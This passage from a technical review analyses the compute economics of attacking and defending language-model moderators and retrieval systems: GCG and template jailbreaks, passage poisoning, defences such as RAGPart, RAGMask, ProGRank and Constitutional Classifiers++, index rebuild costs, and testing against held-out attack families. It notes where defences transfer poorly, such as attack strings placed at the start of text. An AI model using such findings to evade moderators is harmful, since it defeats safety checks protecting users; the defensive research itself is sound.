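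The slope describes how the two amounts of compute grow relative to each other, not which is larger. $D_{\text{def}}$ is the compute for a whole training run, which protects the model on every input, while $A$ is the compute for an attack on a single input. Training that uses a thousand times as much compute as one attack could still be worthwhile if the moderator faces a million attacks, but it could be a poor use of compute if a single successful attack does most of the damage.

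Larger models may eventually shift the advantage to the defender, because they raise $c$. Suppose switching to a model ten times the size multiplies a company's training bill by ten but the attacker's bill by twenty. The switch favours the company, although further training of either model still favours the attacker because the slope for each remains 0.7. In the spam experiment, the lines for larger models lay higher, and Howe and colleagues suggest that if the trend continues, large enough models might cost more to attack than to defend.

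That prediction extends a trend from a few simple tasks to models much larger than any in the experiment. It also depends on attackers continuing to use something like GCG. A more efficient attack would lower $A$ for every model, though a more efficient method of finding training examples could help the defence. Howe and colleagues mention one such method, perturbing a model's internal vectors. Larger models can also be more attractive targets because they are more capable.

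The calculation also assumes that the attacker pays to run the target. This is true of someone who downloads a public moderator and attacks it on their own hardware. When someone instead sends prompts to a company's live moderator, the company pays for the compute. A larger model makes each attempt more expensive for the company and protects against this attacker only if it increases the number of attempts they need.

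### When the attack changes

All these slopes are for attacks that the model trained on, and the balance was worse for the defence when the attack was one it hadn't trained on. Howe and colleagues tested attacks that chose the tokens by a different method and attacks that put them in a different place.

Training on GCG also protected classifiers of all sizes against BEAST, the weaker attack. Robustness to BEAST improved roughly in proportion to robustness to GCG, and model size had little effect on this transfer. Training on random tokens helped less against GCG. It lowered GCG's success rate against small models from above 95% to below 75%, but protected larger models much less. The team suspects that small models learn a simple rule about strange endings that larger models need less. These results favor training on the strongest attack a developer has the compute to run, although both concern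 strings of odd tokens at the end of the text.

Protection from adversarial training transferred less well to attacks that moved the string. In one test, GCG placed its ten tokens 90% of the way through the text instead of at the end. The larger Pythia classifiers kept most of their protection, while small ones improved more slowly with training or stopped improving. The model size at which protection began to transfer depended on the task. On spam, it transferred even for the smallest Qwen2.5 classifier, but on the harder harmlessness task, it did not transfer at that size.

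When the attack string moved to the front of the text, robustness did not transfer reliably at any model size. Howe and colleagues ran this test with only one random seed because changing the start of a text forces the model to process everything again, whereas a change near the end lets it reuse earlier calculations. The result is therefore less certain than the others, but it suggests a risk for moderators in retrieval systems, where an attacker's passage may come first, last or in the middle of the input, depending on how the system assembles it. Developers could vary the position of the attacks during training, which the study did not try.

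### Measuring the cost of attacking a generator

A fixed number of attempts can be a poor measure of effort, because one attempt may require far more computation than another. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measures effort in computing operations instead. It studies generators, but the method could also work for moderators.

For each attack, they calculate the share of harmful requests that it gets answered within $\lambda$ attempts, written $\hat R(\lambda)$, and the average compute it has used by then, $\bar C(\lambda)$. Plotting one against the other gives a risk-compute curve. Their main summary figure is the compute at which the attack first succeeds on half the requests:

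$$C_{@0.5}=\min_\lambda\{\bar C(\lambda):\hat R(\lambda)\ge 0.5\}.$$

The table shows results for the chat versions of Qwen2.5 on 200 harmful requests. The template attack hides each request in a ready-made prompt, such as a role-play. Success rates are based on up to ten attempts. One TFLOP is a trillion computing operations.

| Model size | GCG, compute to 50% | GCG success | Templates, compute to 50% | Template success |
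|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 billion | 20.0 TFLOPs | 99% | 8.2 TFLOPs | 99% |
| 3 billion | 173.7 TFLOPs | 81% | 13.4 TFLOPs | 98% |
| 7 billion | 399.7 TFLOPs | 73% | 22.8 TFLOPs | 94% |

The compute for GCG rises twentyfold from the smallest model to the largest, while the compute for templates rises only 2.8-fold. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that model size protects against attacks that require a lot of compute but does little against those that require less. The success rates support this, but the compute figures are harder to interpret because the largest model has about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest. Most of the twentyfold rise therefore comes from each step using more compute, not from GCG needing many more steps.

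The template figures also include the compute for an eight-billion-parameter judge that checks every reply. The judge uses about the same compute for every target and accounts for nearly all of the smallest target's total, so the compute for a template attack appears to rise slowly with model size. An attacker who checked the replies by hand wouldn't need the judge. The absolute figures also look doubtful, because the paper's formula and text lengths give about 32 TFLOPs for one judge call, which is more than the reported total for templates on any of the three models.

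Additional training didn't always make generators safer. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested attack templates on four successive versions of Tulu 3, an eight-billion-parameter model. The templates succeeded on every request against the original model and on 50% after it had trained on example answers. The success rate then rose to 67% after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and to 90% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. Developers use these later stages mainly for purposes other than safety, so a developer who tests an early version and releases a later one may overestimate the released model's robustness.

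Safety training can also make a model more robust to one attack and less robust to another. An attack in which another language model keeps rewording the request succeeded 98% of the time against Qwen3-4B, but 75% against a version given further reinforcement learning for safety with adversarial prompts in ordinary language. GCG's success rate rose from 36% against the original to 67% against the safety-trained version. Protection also varied by subject. Under the template attack, reaching a 50% success rate against the safety-trained version took about five times as much compute for harassment as for cybercrime.

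Attackers can save some compute by optimising their attack on a smaller model. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised GCG endings on the smallest Qwen2.5 model, and these succeeded on 15% of requests against Qwen3-8B, which has about 16 times as many parameters. Further optimisation on the small model soon stopped helping, but the result still weakens the argument that large models are safe because attacking them directly takes a lot of compute. The team did not test attacks that adapt to a particular defence, which would probably reduce the compute needed further.

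### Curves for retrievers

The closest equivalent for retrievers is *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* by Liu, de Rijke and colleagues (2025), who trained BERT retrievers with 0.5 million to 87 million parameters on 30,000 to 480,000 query-passage pairs. Their attack swapped important words for synonyms, as *PRADA* does, to raise documents ranked between 100th and 1,000th. They measured robustness by a contrastive loss on the attacked documents, so a lower value means a more robust retriever.

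Without adversarial training, the losses were too erratic to fit a curve. After adversarial training they followed a power law in model size $N$:

$$L(N)=\left(\frac{6.94\times10^5}{N}\right)^{1.14}+0.22.$$

By this formula, increasing the model from one million parameters to ten million lowers the loss from 0.88 to 0.27. Increasing it further to 87 million lowers the loss only to 0.224, close to the floor of 0.22. The classifiers in the study by Howe and colleagues also behaved more predictably after adversarial training.

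A second curve shows how the largest English model's loss falls with more training data, from 0.22 with 30,000 pairs to 0.09 with 480,000. The two curves should almost agree for the largest model with the most data, but the first gives a loss of 0.22 there and the second gives 0.09. This discrepancy is a good reason not to extend either curve far beyond the tested range. Liu and colleagues extend them far beyond it when they estimate that improving both robustness and effectiveness by 10% over a leading retriever would take ten times the training data and a model with 175 billion parameters, about 2,000 times the size of the largest they tested.

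They also conclude that robustness depends more on data and effectiveness more on model size. If so, spending too much of a fixed budget on a larger model would leave too little for data, which would hurt robustness before it hurt effectiveness. However, the evidence comes largely from tests on unfamiliar datasets. The fitted exponents for the synonym attack don't clearly support the conclusion. The exponent for model size is higher for robustness than for effectiveness (1.14 against 0.87), and the exponent for data is slightly lower (0.80 against 0.87).

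The evidence on larger retrievers comes from models with no adversarial training. In a study of retrievers built on large language models, Li and colleagues ran the same poisoning attack on three sizes of Qwen3. On HotpotQA, the attack's success rate fell from 25.1% with 0.6 billion parameters to 11.0% with 8 billion. On Natural Questions, the 4-billion-parameter version resisted the attack slightly better than the 8-billion one. They warn that size doesn't predict robustness across retriever families, and that three models from one family don't establish a general law.

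Retrieval also adds variables that a classifier doesn't have, such as corpus size. In *SilentRetrieval*, Qian (2026) found that when a corpus grew from 100,000 passages to 21 million, the share of queries with a poisoned passage in the top ten fell only from 86.4% to 74.2%. Corpus growth helped much more in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, where the added passages were correct answers to the target questions. The number of passages therefore probably matters less than how many of them compete with the planted one.

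The number of queries matters too, because one planted passage can affect many of them. Howe and colleagues ran a separate search for every input, so their cost per attack is easy to define. For a retriever, suppose an attacker plants $m$ passages at a cost of $A$ each and reaches a share $\rho$ of $Q$ future queries. The cost per affected query is

$$\frac{mA}{\rho Q}.$$

If twice as many people use the system, this cost halves without any further work by the attacker.

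Li and colleagues compared attacks using 10 and 50 planted passages, and the benefit of the larger attack depended on the retriever and dataset. Against Contriever on Natural Questions, the success rate rose from 78.8% to 94.8%, so the attacker had to plant roughly four times as many passages per affected query. Against the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on HotpotQA, it rose from 0.8% to 11.0%, and the number of passages per affected query fell by almost two thirds. A test with only ten passages would have made Qwen3 look nearly immune.

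No published study appears to combine these measurements for adversarially trained retrievers. Liu, de Rijke and colleagues vary model size and data but use one attack at one strength. Tamber and colleagues compare two search budgets but use one size of retriever and one corpus. A full equivalent of the classifier study would train retrievers of several sizes with increasing amounts of adversarial training, then attack each one with longer searches and more planted passages in corpora of different sizes. It would report the compute needed to reach a fixed share of new queries, such as 2%. The slope below 1 has been measured only for classifiers, so nobody knows whether extra compute favours the attacker or the defender of a retriever.

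## What it costs to deploy and update the hardened models

Training a hardened retriever often takes less compute than reprocessing the collection it searches. Tamber and colleagues trained theirs in about 20 hours on one GPU, but an operator with a large collection then has to run the new model over every stored passage before anyone can search with it. A moderator has no stored passages to reprocess, so a new version can replace the old one immediately. Its main drawbacks are the compute it uses on every query and the harmless requests it refuses.

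### Why a new passage encoder needs a new index

*Domain-matched Pre-training Tasks for Dense Retrieval* (2021) explains that passage vectors don't depend on the query encoder. The stored vectors therefore stay current if developers change only the query encoder, but all of them go out of date if the passage encoder changes. Many retrievers use one network for both jobs, so ordinary fine-tuning changes both encoders.

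Suppose a search company has one billion passages, and each processor encodes 2,000 a second. One update takes

$$\frac{10^9}{2{,}000}=500{,}000\text{ seconds}\approx 139\text{ processor-hours},$$

about seven times as long as the training run. Weekly updates would take more than 7,200 processor-hours a year, and quarterly ones about 560. The assumed speed may be optimistic. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When the Bill Falls*, needed 31 to 187 milliseconds to encode 50 passages on one GPU, depending on the model, or about 270 to 1,600 passages a second. At those speeds a billion passages would take roughly 170 to 1,040 hours, though larger batches would probably run faster. For a small collection the cost hardly matters. At 2,000 a second, the 8.8 million passages of MS MARCO take 74 minutes and a company wiki with 100,000 takes less than one.

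Operators of large collections have a strong reason to leave the passage encoder unchanged. According to *Learning from What You Retrieve* (2026), industrial systems often freeze the index and adapt only the query encoder. *Learning to Retrieve via Reinforcement Learning in Embedding Space* (2026) starts with two copies of the same model, freezes the document encoder, and trains the query encoder with a penalty for moving query vectors far from their original positions. Some such limit seems sensible, because *Learning from What You Retrieve* warns that certain query-only updates distort the vector space.

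Query-only training is a poor fit for hardening, however. Suppose an odd token moves the cleaning-spray advertisement's vector from $v$ to $v'$. The dot-product score changes by

$$E_Q(q)\cdot(v'-v),$$

and with a frozen passage encoder, $v'-v$ stays the same. Training can turn the query vector away from that direction, but an attacker can try thousands of other tokens, and the query vector still has to stay close to the correct passages. Ordinary fine-tuning also seems to depend heavily on the passage encoder. In *Towards Universal Dense Retrieval for Open-domain Question Answering* (2021), training only the passage encoder on a new set of factual questions worked as well on those questions as training both encoders.

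As a compromise, *DEPT* (2026) trains the whole model but keeps its document vectors close to the stored ones, so that new queries can search the old index. If a retriever were hardened this way, only passages added later would go through the new encoder, and poisoned passages already in the index would keep the high-scoring vectors that the old one gave them. An operator could fix much of this by re-encoding only text from untrusted writers, such as customers' tickets, provided that hardening barely moves the vectors of ordinary passages.

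Rerankers store no vectors, so updating one does not require re-encoding the documents. Tamber and colleagues' reranker also gained more from adversarial training than their retriever did. An operator with a very large index could therefore update the reranker often and the retriever rarely, though the reranker can still only rank the documents that the retriever shortlists.

### Chunks, versions and rollback

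The index also depends on how the system splits documents. A document of length $T$, split into chunks of length $c$ that overlap by $o$, gives about

$$n=\frac{T-o}{c-o}$$

chunks. A page of 2,048 characters gives four chunks of 512 characters without overlap, or five if they overlap by 128. With 128-character chunks and no overlap, it gives 16. Shorter chunks weakened PoisonedRAG in the tests by Nie and colleagues, but going from 512 characters to 128 quadruples the number of vectors to store and search. It also means encoding the whole collection again, even with the same encoder. An operator who wants to change both the chunk size and the encoder can test each change on a sample, then make them together and pay for re-encoding once.

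In the usual upgrade procedure that Zhao and colleagues describe, the operator encodes the collection with the new model, builds a second index, tests it, switches traffic to it and retires the old one. Until the operator retires the old index, the system stores both and writes every new document to each. A billion vectors of 768 four-byte numbers take about 3.1 terabytes, so two sets take about 6.1.

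Each index needs a record of the encoder version, the chunking rule and any standard instruction that the encoder adds to the text. The query encoder has to switch when the index does, and so does anything else that relies on the vectors, such as a similarity cut-off or ShieldRAG's safety network. *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* (2025) describes this difficulty in a working system, where limited capacity usually forces operators to drop old vectors when new ones arrive. Developers then have to retrain the models that used the old vectors, unless a linear map makes the new vectors compatible with them.

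Rolling back is quick only while the old index still exists and is up to date. If the system stops writing to it after the switch, a rollback loses recent documents. Missed deletions are a greater security risk, because a rollback would restore any poisoned page that staff removed only from the new index. Any rollback would also bring back the weakness that the new encoder fixed.

Zhao and colleagues also tested ways to keep using the old index during an upgrade, including adapters, which convert the new model's query vectors into the old model's vector space. They tried five kinds of adapter on 15 pairs of old and new models. For 14 pairs, even the best adapter retrieved fewer relevant passages than keeping the old model, and for the other pair the gain was only 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. An adapter might work better for a hardened retriever, because it is a fine-tuned copy of the old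 one. But the retriever would still search vectors from the unhardened passage encoder, so much of the benefit of hardening would be lost.

Another method uses the old index to retrieve 50 candidates and the new encoder to score them, encoding any that it hasn't yet processed. For one pair of models, this came within 0.0023 of the new model's recall, the share of relevant passages that appear in the top ten. Serving several thousand queries required encoding about 26% of a million-passage collection, but less than 4% of the full 8.8 million. The operator still has to encode the rest before retiring the old index.

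With this method, a hardened encoder would score every passage in the results from the first day. But an attacker who filled all 50 candidate places through the old index could still keep correct passages out. Zhao and colleagues tested only ordinary searches, so nobody has measured how much protection the method would give.

### Defences that don't retrain the retriever

Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025), in *RAGPart & RAGMask*, proposed two defences that leave the retriever's parameters unchanged. RAGPart relies on dense retrievers giving part of a document a similar vector to the whole. It splits each document into $N$ fragments, encodes them separately and averages the vectors of every group of $k$ fragments. With $N=5$ and $k=3$ there are

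$$\binom{5}{3}=10$$

groups, so each document has one vector in each of ten indexes. The system searches all ten and keeps the documents that appear most often in the top results.

Suppose someone inserts the question about dangerous mixtures into one of the cleaning-spray advertisement's five fragments. That fragment scores 0.9 and the other four score 0.3. Six of the ten groups contain the poisoned fragment, but their average score is 0.5. A relevant page whose fragments all score 0.6 ranks above the advertisement in every index.

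The protection weakens as the attacker poisons more fragments. Pathmanathan and colleagues assume that a group fails only if it contains at least two poisoned fragments. If two fragments are poisoned, three of the ten groups fail and the vote is still correct, but a third poisoned fragment raises the number of failed groups to seven. An attacker who knew about RAGPart could repeat the question in all five fragments of the document. The researchers tested attacks that spread odd tokens through a document, but they report no tests with repeated questions.

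When a query arrives, RAGMask retrieves extra candidates, hides a few tokens at a time and measures how far the similarity score falls. It removes any piece whose absence lowers the score by a margin $\delta$ or more, then ranks the shortened passages. For 20 candidates of 100 tokens each, with ten tokens hidden at a time, this requires 200 additional encodings per query, which take a tenth of a second at 2,000 encodings a second. The words that make a passage relevant also raise its score, so RAGMask can remove them and push correct pages down too. For example, hiding "bleach and ammonia" would lower the score of the safety page.

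The table gives results on Natural Questions, averaged over four retrievers. In the fluent rewrites, a language model paraphrases an irrelevant document so that it ranks highly without copying the query.

| Measure | No defence | RAGPart | RAGMask |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HotFlip attack success | 44.0% | 0.3% | 3.3% |
| Success of copying the query into a document | 70.5% | 1.3% | 6.3% |
| Fluent rewrite success | 80.3% | 5.3% | 6.8% |
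| Queries with a relevant document retrieved, no attack | 74.0% | 49.3% | 60.8% |

The last row shows large losses in ordinary retrieval, although Pathmanathan and colleagues say that both methods preserve it. With RAGPart, the share of queries that retrieved a relevant document fell by a third. RAGMask's results are harder to interpret because the paper labels them as using one-token masks for ordinary search and ten-token masks for attacks.

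In a separate test on finance questions, RAGMask with $\delta=0.01$ cut the success rate of fluent rewrites from 95% to 7%, but it also cut the share of ordinary queries that retrieved a relevant document from 74% to 66%. Raising $\delta$ to 0.1 removed the loss on ordinary queries but let 49% of attacks succeed.

Yin, Qi and Cheng (2026), in *ProGRank*, look for fragile scores instead. They suspect that a passage optimised against the retriever owes its high rank to a few tokens, so small disturbances should affect it more than an ordinary passage. For each candidate, ProGRank makes 20 runs in which it drops random tokens and switches off random parts of the encoder. In run $r$, it computes the gradient $g_r$ of the similarity score with respect to the parameters of one small layer. It then measures how well the gradients agree:

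$$\text{Rep}=\frac{\left\lVert\frac{1}{R}\sum_r g_r\right\rVert}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{R}\sum_r\lVert g_r\rVert^2}},$$

where $R$ is the number of runs. If all the gradients are the same, the result is 1. If half are $(1,0)$ and half are $(0,1)$, it is 0.71. ProGRank takes the negative logarithm as a penalty, which gives 0 in the first case and 0.35 in the second. A second penalty depends on how far the most unusual runs are from the average. ProGRank subtracts both from the similarity score, with somewhat more weight for high-scoring passages.

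In tests with three poisoning attacks, ProGRank cut the share of answers that a language-model judge matched to the attacker's from 76–91%, depending on the dataset, to 0% on all three datasets. When the researchers adapted the attacks to evade ProGRank, the rate was 1.6% to 3.4%. These are strong results, but the tests used only 100 queries per dataset, 20 of them for choosing settings, and 50 clean passages per query. Ordinary answers improved on one dataset and got worse on two. On HotpotQA, average overlap with the correct answers fell from 0.44 to 0.30.

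ProGRank took 4.73 seconds per query on average. GRADA, another reranking defence, took 0.90 seconds, and a filter called GMTP took 14.60. RAGuard, an earlier system that also repeats generation with passages left out, took 118.17. Running ProGRank on about 106,000 queries takes as long as encoding a billion passages at 2,000 a second, and a busy service could receive more queries than that in a day. The comparison is rough because the hardware differs and the 4.73 seconds cover the whole pipeline. Testing fewer candidates would reduce the time per query.

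| Defence | Work before deployment | Additional work per query |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Train the retriever and encode every passage again | None |
| RAGPart, five fragments in groups of three | Encode every passage again in fragments and store ten vectors per document | Nine more searches and a vote |
| RAGMask | None | About 200 encodings in the example above |
| ProGRank | None | 20 gradient runs for each candidate |

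RAGPart avoids retraining but still requires re-encoding the passages, and for a billion passages it would need about 31 terabytes of vectors. RAGMask and ProGRank suit an operator with a huge collection and few queries. A company with 100,000 passages can re-encode them so quickly that avoiding the work doesn't justify slower or worse search.

The reported protection isn't directly comparable with that from adversarial training, because Tamber and colleagues attacked each hardened model itself, while Pathmanathan and colleagues built their attacks against the plain retriever and then switched on the defence. None of the three defences solves the problem of false passages. Pathmanathan and colleagues say that their defence can't stop a false passage that already matches the query. A well-written false passage may also match the query as steadily as a true one, which would leave ProGRank nothing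 to detect.

### Checking answers in context at lower cost

A moderator runs on every query, so small savings in compute add up. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced the compute its classifiers use while making them harder to fool. Earlier versions could miss harmful exchanges when the prompt and the answer each looked harmless alone. Anthropic replaced the separate input and output classifiers with one exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with its prompt while Claude is writing. The exchange classifier needed no new training method, but it used 50% more compute because a larger model now read the answers.

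To reduce this, the team put a smaller classifier in front. If the small classifier costs $c_1$ per exchange, the large one costs $c_2$, and a share $f$ of traffic goes on to the large one, the average cost is

$$c_1+f\,c_2.$$

The small classifier uses about a third as much compute as the large one and passes about 10% of traffic on to it. Average compute is therefore $0.33+0.10=0.43$ of what the large classifier would use on all traffic. Many false alarms from the small classifier are acceptable because a flag leads to a second check, not a refusal. The complete system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, though much of that saving came from newer models and better engineering.

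The production version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of numbers that Claude already calculates as it writes. The probe therefore adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate four-billion-parameter classifier.

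Training the probe is awkward because each label covers a whole exchange, while a harmful exchange may begin with harmless text. The team averages the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens and weights the loss at position $t$ by

$$w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\bar z_j/\tau}},$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score and $\tau$ is 1. If the scores at three positions are −4, −4 and 3, the last gets 99.8% of the weight. The probe can then treat the opening as harmless without a penalty. A false alarm in a harmless exchange gets a large weight, so training discourages it strongly.

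In production, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combined their scores. This worked better than using either alone, probably because the two made different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues, citing OpenAI's 2025 system cards, note that OpenAI uses a similar two-stage design, but its first stage looks for a topic such as biology instead of signs of an attack.

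In the table, a high-risk finding is an attack that succeeded on at least six of eight forbidden questions, judged by the half-detail standard used in the prototype's human test. Compute is shown relative to that of the last-generation system.

| System | Relative compute | Refusals of production traffic | High-risk findings | Findings per million red-team queries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Last generation | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 18.7 |
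| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 8.9 |
| Two-stage system | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 |
| Production version | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 |

The compute saving is large and clear, but the ranking by robustness is much less certain. If the production version were as vulnerable per query as the two-stage system, testers would make 1.7 findings on average in 198,000 queries. Assuming findings are independent, the chance of their making one or none would be about 48%, and even at the last generation's rate it would be about 12%. The programmes also used different questions and rewards, and the classifiers protected different versions of Claude.

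Test results also depend on the testers' skill, so a low rate of findings among bounty hunters is weak evidence of how a system would fare against a well-equipped attacker. In the bounty programme for the two-stage system, no single attack got detailed answers to all the questions. But Cunningham and colleagues note in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that system, with substantial effort and automated tools. Bounty hunters found no universal jailbreak for the production version in about 1,700 hours of testing, and the paper reports no equivalent result from outside experts.

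A refusal rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals per million queries, or 5,000 a day for a service that handles ten million queries a day. Most of these refusals are probably mistakes if real attacks are rare. If ten of every million queries were forbidden and the system caught all ten, the other 490 refusals would be mistakes. The mistakes may also fall mainly on scientists, because the probe on its own flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

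A company that rents its language model through an API usually can't use a probe, because it can't see the model's internal activations. A company that runs its own model has to train a new probe whenever it changes the model, much as it has to rebuild an index after changing the passage encoder, but training a probe takes very little compute.

### Deciding when to retrain

A new attack isn't always a reason to retrain. Developers first need to reproduce it and find out whether the model, the policy or the surrounding software failed. For example, retraining wouldn't have fixed the software error behind one apparent jailbreak of Anthropic's prototype. The quickest remedy for poisoned passages is to delete them and block the account that added them.

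Operators can also temporarily lower a moderator's threshold. Suppose a new attack scores around 0.4 and the threshold is 0.5. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 would immediately stop most of these attempts, but if refusals rose from 0.05% to 0.15%, the system would refuse another 1,000 queries in every million. Retraining makes more sense when reworded versions of the attack also work, or when harmless queries get the same scores as the attack, so that no threshold separates them.

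How soon to retrain depends on the damage in the meantime. If an attack succeeds $r$ times a day, each success costs $h$, and the next planned update is $T$ days away, waiting costs about

$$r\,h\,T.$$

An early update is worthwhile if the expected harm it would prevent exceeds the cost of another round of training and testing. For a retriever, that cost includes re-encoding the collection, so it makes sense to combine several fixes into one update and rely on deletion, access controls and the reranker until then. This calculation is better suited to attacks involving hotel advertisements than to those involving weapons, where a single successful attack may be unacceptable.

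Retraining on the new attack alone can damage older protections, because the updates that fix one weakness also change parameters the model uses elsewhere. Safety training made one Qwen3 model less robust to GCG in this way. Developers can reduce the risk by mixing old attacks and harmless examples into each training run, as Howe and colleagues did with their growing pool.

Teams that retrain a hardened model need to check each attack family separately, because the average can rise even when the model gets worse against one family. Suppose a moderator blocks 95% of attacks from each of ten old families and 20% from a new one, an average of 88% across the eleven families. After retraining, it blocks 95% of the new attacks but only 60% from one old family, with the other nine unchanged. The average rises to 92%, although attacks from that old family now get through 40% of the time instead of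 5%.

Cunningham and colleagues recommend regular human red-teaming as well as automated tests, since developers who rely only on synthetic tests may raise their scores without improving the defence. They ran the production version on real traffic for a month before its release to measure how much it would refuse. Keeping the previous model and its thresholds during such a trial makes a rollback simple, since a moderator has no index to restore.

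## Testing against attacks left out of training

A moderator that blocks 95% of the attacks in a test may have learned to recognise attacks in general, or only the output of the programs that wrote its training examples. Most tests don't distinguish between the two, because their attacks come from the same programs. To measure robustness transfer, developers have to leave a whole attack family out of training and then test the finished model on it.

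### New examples from a familiar source

Suppose a company uses a program to insert hotel advertisements into support tickets. It trains its retriever on 10,000 of these tickets and tests it on another 1,000 that were not used in training. If the program always puts the advertisement in the last paragraph, a retriever that gives last paragraphs little weight will pass the test. It could still fail when a customer puts an advertisement in the first paragraph.

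In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much testing on the same datasets used for training overstates performance. Fomin trained linear probes to detect malicious prompts from a language model's internal activations, using about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets. When the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, the probe for Llama 3.1 8B scored a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one 99.6% of the time. When Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it, the figure fell to 91.2%. Across four language models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

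Accuracy fell much more on some datasets. It fell from 99.5% to 79.4% on attempts to extract a password, and from 99.2% to 82.6% on the Enron emails. The Enron emails are all harmless, so the probe's false alarm rate on ordinary office email rose from under 1% to about 17%. These comparisons are approximate because the two tests used different samples of each dataset. A second classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from the same activations 89% of the time. Most of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a probe that recognises the source can often get the label right without detecting an attack. This can't fully explain the losses, because accuracy also fell on datasets that contained both malicious and harmless prompts.

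### Choosing families and filling in the table

Leaving a dataset out of training isn't enough to test a model on unfamiliar attacks if a similar dataset stays in. When Fomin left out one of two datasets of plain harmful requests at a time, accuracy on the omitted dataset averaged 71.1%. Leaving out both lowered it to 44.6%. Attacks with different names or authors still belong to the same family if they work in the same way.

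Research on images shows how much the choice of left-out attacks matters. *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) trained a detector on images altered by FGSM. The detector then identified other gradient-based attacks with an average accuracy of 99.8%, but these included PGD, which is a multi-step version of FGSM. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) used a more varied set of attacks, including four new ones, and found that existing defences for image classifiers gave little protection against attacks their developers hadn't anticipated.

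For language models, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) sorts jailbreaks by how they get past safety controls and includes attacks from eight categories. It keeps the specific attacks secret, which makes it harder for developers to train on them but prevents outsiders from checking how different they are.

Once the developers have chosen the attack families, for each one they train a model on all the others, then test every model on all the families. They also need a model with no adversarial training and one trained on all the families. The table shows how the results might look for a moderator, using invented attack success rates.

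| Families left out of training | Role-play | Ciphers | Odd-token endings | Professional pretexts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All four | 70% | 85% | 90% | 75% |
| Role-play | **25%** | 3% | 4% | 6% |
| Ciphers | 2% | **45%** | 4% | 5% |
| Odd-token endings | 3% | 3% | **50%** | 6% |
| Professional pretexts | 2% | 3% | 4% | **60%** |
| None | 2% | 3% | 4% | 5% |

The bold figures measure resistance to unfamiliar families. To calculate how much of the benefit carries over, let $a_0$ be the success rate with no adversarial training, $a_{\text{out}}$ the rate with the family left out, and $a_{\text{in}}$ the rate with it included:

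$$T=\frac{a_0-a_{\text{out}}}{a_0-a_{\text{in}}}.$$

$T$ is $(70-25)/(70-2)$, or about 66%, for role-play and $(75-60)/(75-5)$, or about 21%, for professional pretexts. A moderator trained on the other three families would therefore have little protection against someone who claims to be a security auditor.

Every model in the table should have the same number of training examples. Otherwise, leaving out a large family also tests the effect of having less data. The developers should train each model several times with different random seeds, since a difference of a few points may be due to chance. They also have to choose the threshold without using examples from the family they left out. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of prompt-injection detectors, sets the threshold on one dataset of direct prompts and keeps it fixed for all the other datasets, which include instructions hidden in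 emails and tables.

The same table works for retrievers, with planted passages in place of prompts. Tamber and colleagues' correlations, described earlier, provide similar information, but an operator also needs the success rates.

### Results with families left out

*Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) tests AlphaSteer, a method that changes a language model's activations so that it refuses harmful requests. The test shows how the results change as developers add attack families to the training data one at a time. Like developers of a separate moderator, AlphaSteer's developers have to choose which attacks to train on. The figures are percentage harm scores for the model's answers, and lower is better.

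| Families in training | GCG | AutoDAN | GPTFuzz | PAIR | TAP | Few-shot |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GCG | 8.8 | 35.8 | 27.1 | 38.5 | 41.3 | 18.8 |
| GCG and AutoDAN | 8.1 | 1.9 | 24.4 | 37.5 | 38.4 | 16.7 |
| GCG, AutoDAN and GPTFuzz | 8.4 | 1.5 | 4.2 | 35.7 | 36.7 | 16.4 |
| All six | 8.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 7.8 | 7.2 | 6.8 |

Adding AutoDAN to the training data cut that attack's score from 35.8 to 1.9, but lowered the scores of the four attacks still left out by only one to three points. A developer who looked only at the attacks already used in training in each row would think the defence worked well from the start. PAIR and TAP are similar attacks in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the request. The study added both at once, so it doesn't show how much training on one would have helped against the other.

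*Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) reports a similar pattern for jailbreak types its classifier hadn't trained on. The classifier detected three types with close relatives in the training data almost perfectly, but did worse the more distinctive a type was.

Other studies report almost complete transfer. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) left each of four methods for making a language model reveal its hidden instructions out of training. The detector caught at least 99.9% of the attacks from every method, with no false alarms. But all four methods are used to extract the same information, so a detector could succeed by recognising requests for it.

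*BASIS* (2026) tested probes that detect injected instructions, using every pairing of training and test type among six types of injection. The types are different ways of presenting an instruction, such as telling the model to ignore earlier text or pretending that its task is finished. When the training and test types differed, the average log-loss was usually between 0.15 and 0.27, which corresponds to a typical probability of 76% to 86% for the correct label. All six types probably belong to the inserted-text family as defined here, and nobody adapted them to the probes.

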